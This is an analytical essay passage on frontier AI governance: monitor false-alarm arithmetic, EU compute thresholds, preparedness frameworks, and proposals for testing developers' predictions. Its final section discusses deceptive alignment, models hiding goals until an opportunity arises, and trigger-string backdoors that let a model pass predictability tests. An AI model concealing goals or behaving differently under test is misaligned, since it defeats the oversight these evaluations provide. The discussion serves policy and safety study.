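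Outside review may help reduce motivated reasoning. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that four organisations agreed in November 2026 to examine OpenAI's models during training and internal use. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess several claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it can't request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

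### Acting on a weak warning

A warning that a training run will fail is sometimes more likely to be false than true. Suppose 20 of 100 runs fail, and a monitor catches 41% of the failures but also raises false alarms on 20% of the healthy runs. It would give about 8 correct warnings and 16 false ones. The decision trees in Zhao and colleagues' test had these detection and false-alarm rates, but a larger share of the runs in that test failed.

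Of 1,000 runs, 200 will fail and 800 will be healthy. The monitor will raise 82 correct alarms and 160 false ones, so a run with an alarm has a 34% chance of failing (82/242). It will raise no alarm on 118 failing runs and 640 healthy ones, so a run without an alarm still has a 16% chance of failing (118/758). An alarm roughly doubles the odds of failure, and the absence of one lowers them by about a quarter.

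Whether to act depends on what the mistakes cost. Let W be the cost of interrupting a healthy run and H the cost of letting a failing one continue. If p is the chance of failure, interrupting is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)W, that is, when

p > W / (W + H)

The table gives the total loss from the mistakes over 1,000 runs, with W = 1 and assuming that an interruption prevents all the harm from a failing run.

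| Cost of a missed failure (H) | Never interrupt | Interrupt at alarms | Always interrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 278 | 800 |
| 3 | 600 | 514 | 800 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 1,340 | 800 |

The monitor is worth following only when a missed failure is between about 2 and 5.4 times as harmful as a needless interruption. Below that range, the developer should ignore the alarm, and above it, the developer should interrupt every run. When a missed failure is three times as harmful (H = 3), following even this weak monitor reduces the combined harm from failures and interruptions by 14% compared with never interrupting.

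The type of interruption matters as much as the quality of the monitor. Abandoning a healthy run wastes everything the developer has spent on it, so H may be no larger than W if the only harm from a failing run is wasted compute. A short pause wastes far less, so it is reasonable to pause on much weaker evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes such a rule. When an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers.

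The answer also depends on who bears the losses from a failure. If a failing run loses the developer 3 and outsiders another 7, a developer counting only its own loss would follow the alarms, but one counting the total loss of 10 would interrupt every run. Zvi makes a similar point about companies that don't have to pay for the damage their experiments cause.

When the possible harm is severe, the fact that this monitor raises no alarm does not justify proceeding without safeguards. The monitor would have to catch about 97% of failures, with the same rate of false alarms, before the chance of failure without an alarm fell to 1%.

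### Preparing safeguards in advance

Developers need safeguards in place before every risky training run. These take time to build, so developers must estimate when a model will first need them. Laws and company policies differ in how much of this forecasting they require.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has the capabilities that make it a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will. This requires developers to forecast a model's training compute but not its behaviour. For example, a plan to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens implies about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the developer can know before training begins that the model will exceed the threshold.

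The July 2025 version of the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to divide risks into tiers. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and signatories must state their assumptions. They may therefore be forecasting the capabilities of a model that does not yet exist. For example, if the next tier corresponds to a time horizon four times the current one, a developer would have about six months to prepare with the horizon doubling every 89 days, or about thirteen months with it doubling every 196 days. Regulators could score these estimates for accuracy once the models exist.

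Company frameworks have mostly tied their duties to capabilities that a model has already reached. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a system with "High" capability, and also during development for one with "Critical" capability. Neither duty explicitly requires a forecast, but a developer who waits for tests to confirm Critical capability will already have developed the system without the required safeguards. In practice, the developer has to act on a prediction, as OpenAI did when it tightened security for Astra because the model might be Critical. By then the company was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

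In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how it meets California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code. The risk assessments it describes apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and in some cases internally, so they don't cover models that are only planned. Other companies' earlier policies were similar. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compared three companies, found that they typically scheduled evaluations during training and before and after deployment. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes a Google DeepMind policy under which senior bodies review the response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold.

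OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. As InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports, companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to cross a capability threshold. The thresholds would be based on perplexity, the quantity that is easiest to forecast, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a lower value means the model predicts text better.

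A developer could forecast such a crossing with an ordinary scaling law, but small errors could change the predicted date substantially. In the earlier example with three small runs, the fitted curve reaches a perplexity of 7 at about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer misreads the middle loss by 0.01, the curve reaches that perplexity at about 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half as much compute.

The larger problem is that perplexity is only loosely related to harm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI measured its published perplexity values on internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

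Even with an accurate forecast of a model's behaviour, regulators must still estimate the harm that would result. That depends on other quantities, such as how many people would try to misuse the model and how often existing defences would stop them. If an estimate multiplies four such quantities, each typically wrong by a factor of three and independently of the others, the product is typically wrong by a factor of nine. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of organising these calculations, one built on scenarios and the other on networks of conditional probabilities. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, they list validation among the open questions. They also point out that regulatory proposals increasingly require systemic risk assessments, although rigorous quantitative methods for them are lacking.

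### Testing the developer's predictions

Regulators could make more use of developers' forecasts if they knew how good the forecasters were. Chan proposes what he calls a prediction evaluation. In his example, a developer needs a licence to release a high-risk model:

1. The developer submits the model and the results of its own tests.
2. The regulator builds new tests of the same general kind but with more varied inputs.
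3. The developer receives a detailed description of the new tests, in a controlled setting where it can't run them.
4. For each test, the developer predicts whether the model will succeed.
5. The regulator compares the predictions with the results.

A developer whose predictions are little better than chance probably doesn't understand how the model's behaviour generalises. A regulator could then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring, or block release or further training until the predictions improve.

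Asking more questions helps a regulator distinguish developers who can predict a system's behavior from those who are guessing. Suppose half the correct answers are "yes" and the regulator asks 20 questions, with a pass mark of 15. A developer who guesses will pass about 2% of the time, but one whose predictions are right 70% of the time will fail more often than not. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 61, the guesser will still pass about 2% of the time, while the better predictor will pass 98% of the time.

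A developer's accuracy is also hard to judge without a standard of comparison. If the model succeeds on 90% of the tests, a developer can score 90% by always predicting success. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a group who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and training compute. This group would serve as the baseline, as in a skill score.

A regulator may want to penalise underestimates of dangerous capabilities more than overestimates. Chan warns that this would encourage developers to exaggerate. If the penalty for an underestimate is four times as large, a developer that must answer yes or no minimises its expected penalty by answering yes whenever it thinks the chance that the model can do the task is above 20%. Chan suggests also judging the reasoning behind each prediction, or penalising consistent overestimates. The regulator could instead ask for probabilities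 and score them with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. It could then decide for itself how much worse an underestimate is when choosing what to do, without distorting the forecast.

Chan isn't sure that prediction evaluations are worth running. A developer who doubts that its tests generalise could run more tests instead. If those also suggest that the model is safe, the developer may be justified in releasing it even if some results were surprising. Prediction evaluations would also be of little use if nearly everyone were equally bad at predicting.

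His procedure is for a model that already exists. A regulator could adapt it to a planned model by collecting the forecasts before training starts, when the developer has no model to test secretly. The developer might still adjust the training to make the forecasts come true. That would be welcome if it had forecast a low rate of misbehaviour, but less so if it stopped training early to hit a predicted score.

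### Banning models that nobody can predict

Alex Turner proposed a much stricter test in *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* (2023). The government would supply a varied set of prompts, and the developer would have to predict, without running the model, the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. The developer could use other AI systems, but only ones whose outputs it can also predict to this standard. The error, measured on the logarithms of the probabilities and averaged over the prompts, would have to stay below a fixed limit. For example, predicting 30% for a token to which the model gives 60% is an error of 0.69.

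Turner suggested repeating the test at checkpoints, so that a developer would have to understand the partly trained model before continuing. He hoped companies would then invest in understanding their models and prefer designs that are easier to predict. He acknowledged that the test might be too strict, since even a two-layer model with 6.3 million parameters would probably fail it without serious effort.

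The most serious objection in the comments is that a developer could pass the test without learning whether the model has a hidden goal. A capable model might imitate web text perfectly while waiting for an opportunity to pursue another goal. A developer with a good statistical model of web text could predict its outputs on every prompt in the test without knowing what it would do when the opportunity came. The "saferous" system raises the same difficulty, since the test covers only conditions in which models with and without such a goal behave alike. Turner replied that predicting the exact probabilities should reveal something about the model's internal workings, though he was unsure how much. He also suggested asking developers to predict the effects of altering the model's internal activity, which statistics about web text would not help with.

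Developers could also cheat. One commenter suggested that a developer could train a model to give simple, predictable answers unless the prompt begins with a secret string, much as Volkswagen designed cars to behave differently during emissions tests. Turner took this concern seriously. Another commenter pointed out that a developer could pass by correctly predicting that its model will do harm. Turner agreed that the test measures predictability, not safety.

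In June 2023 he withdrew his original claim that passing the test would be enough to justify deployment, but he still thought the test could be useful alongside others. In March 2024 he stopped endorsing the proposal because he no longer believed in deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might behave well in training to conceal a different goal. That removes much of his reason for such a strict test, but a developer may also fail to predict the behavior of a model that isn't hiding anything.
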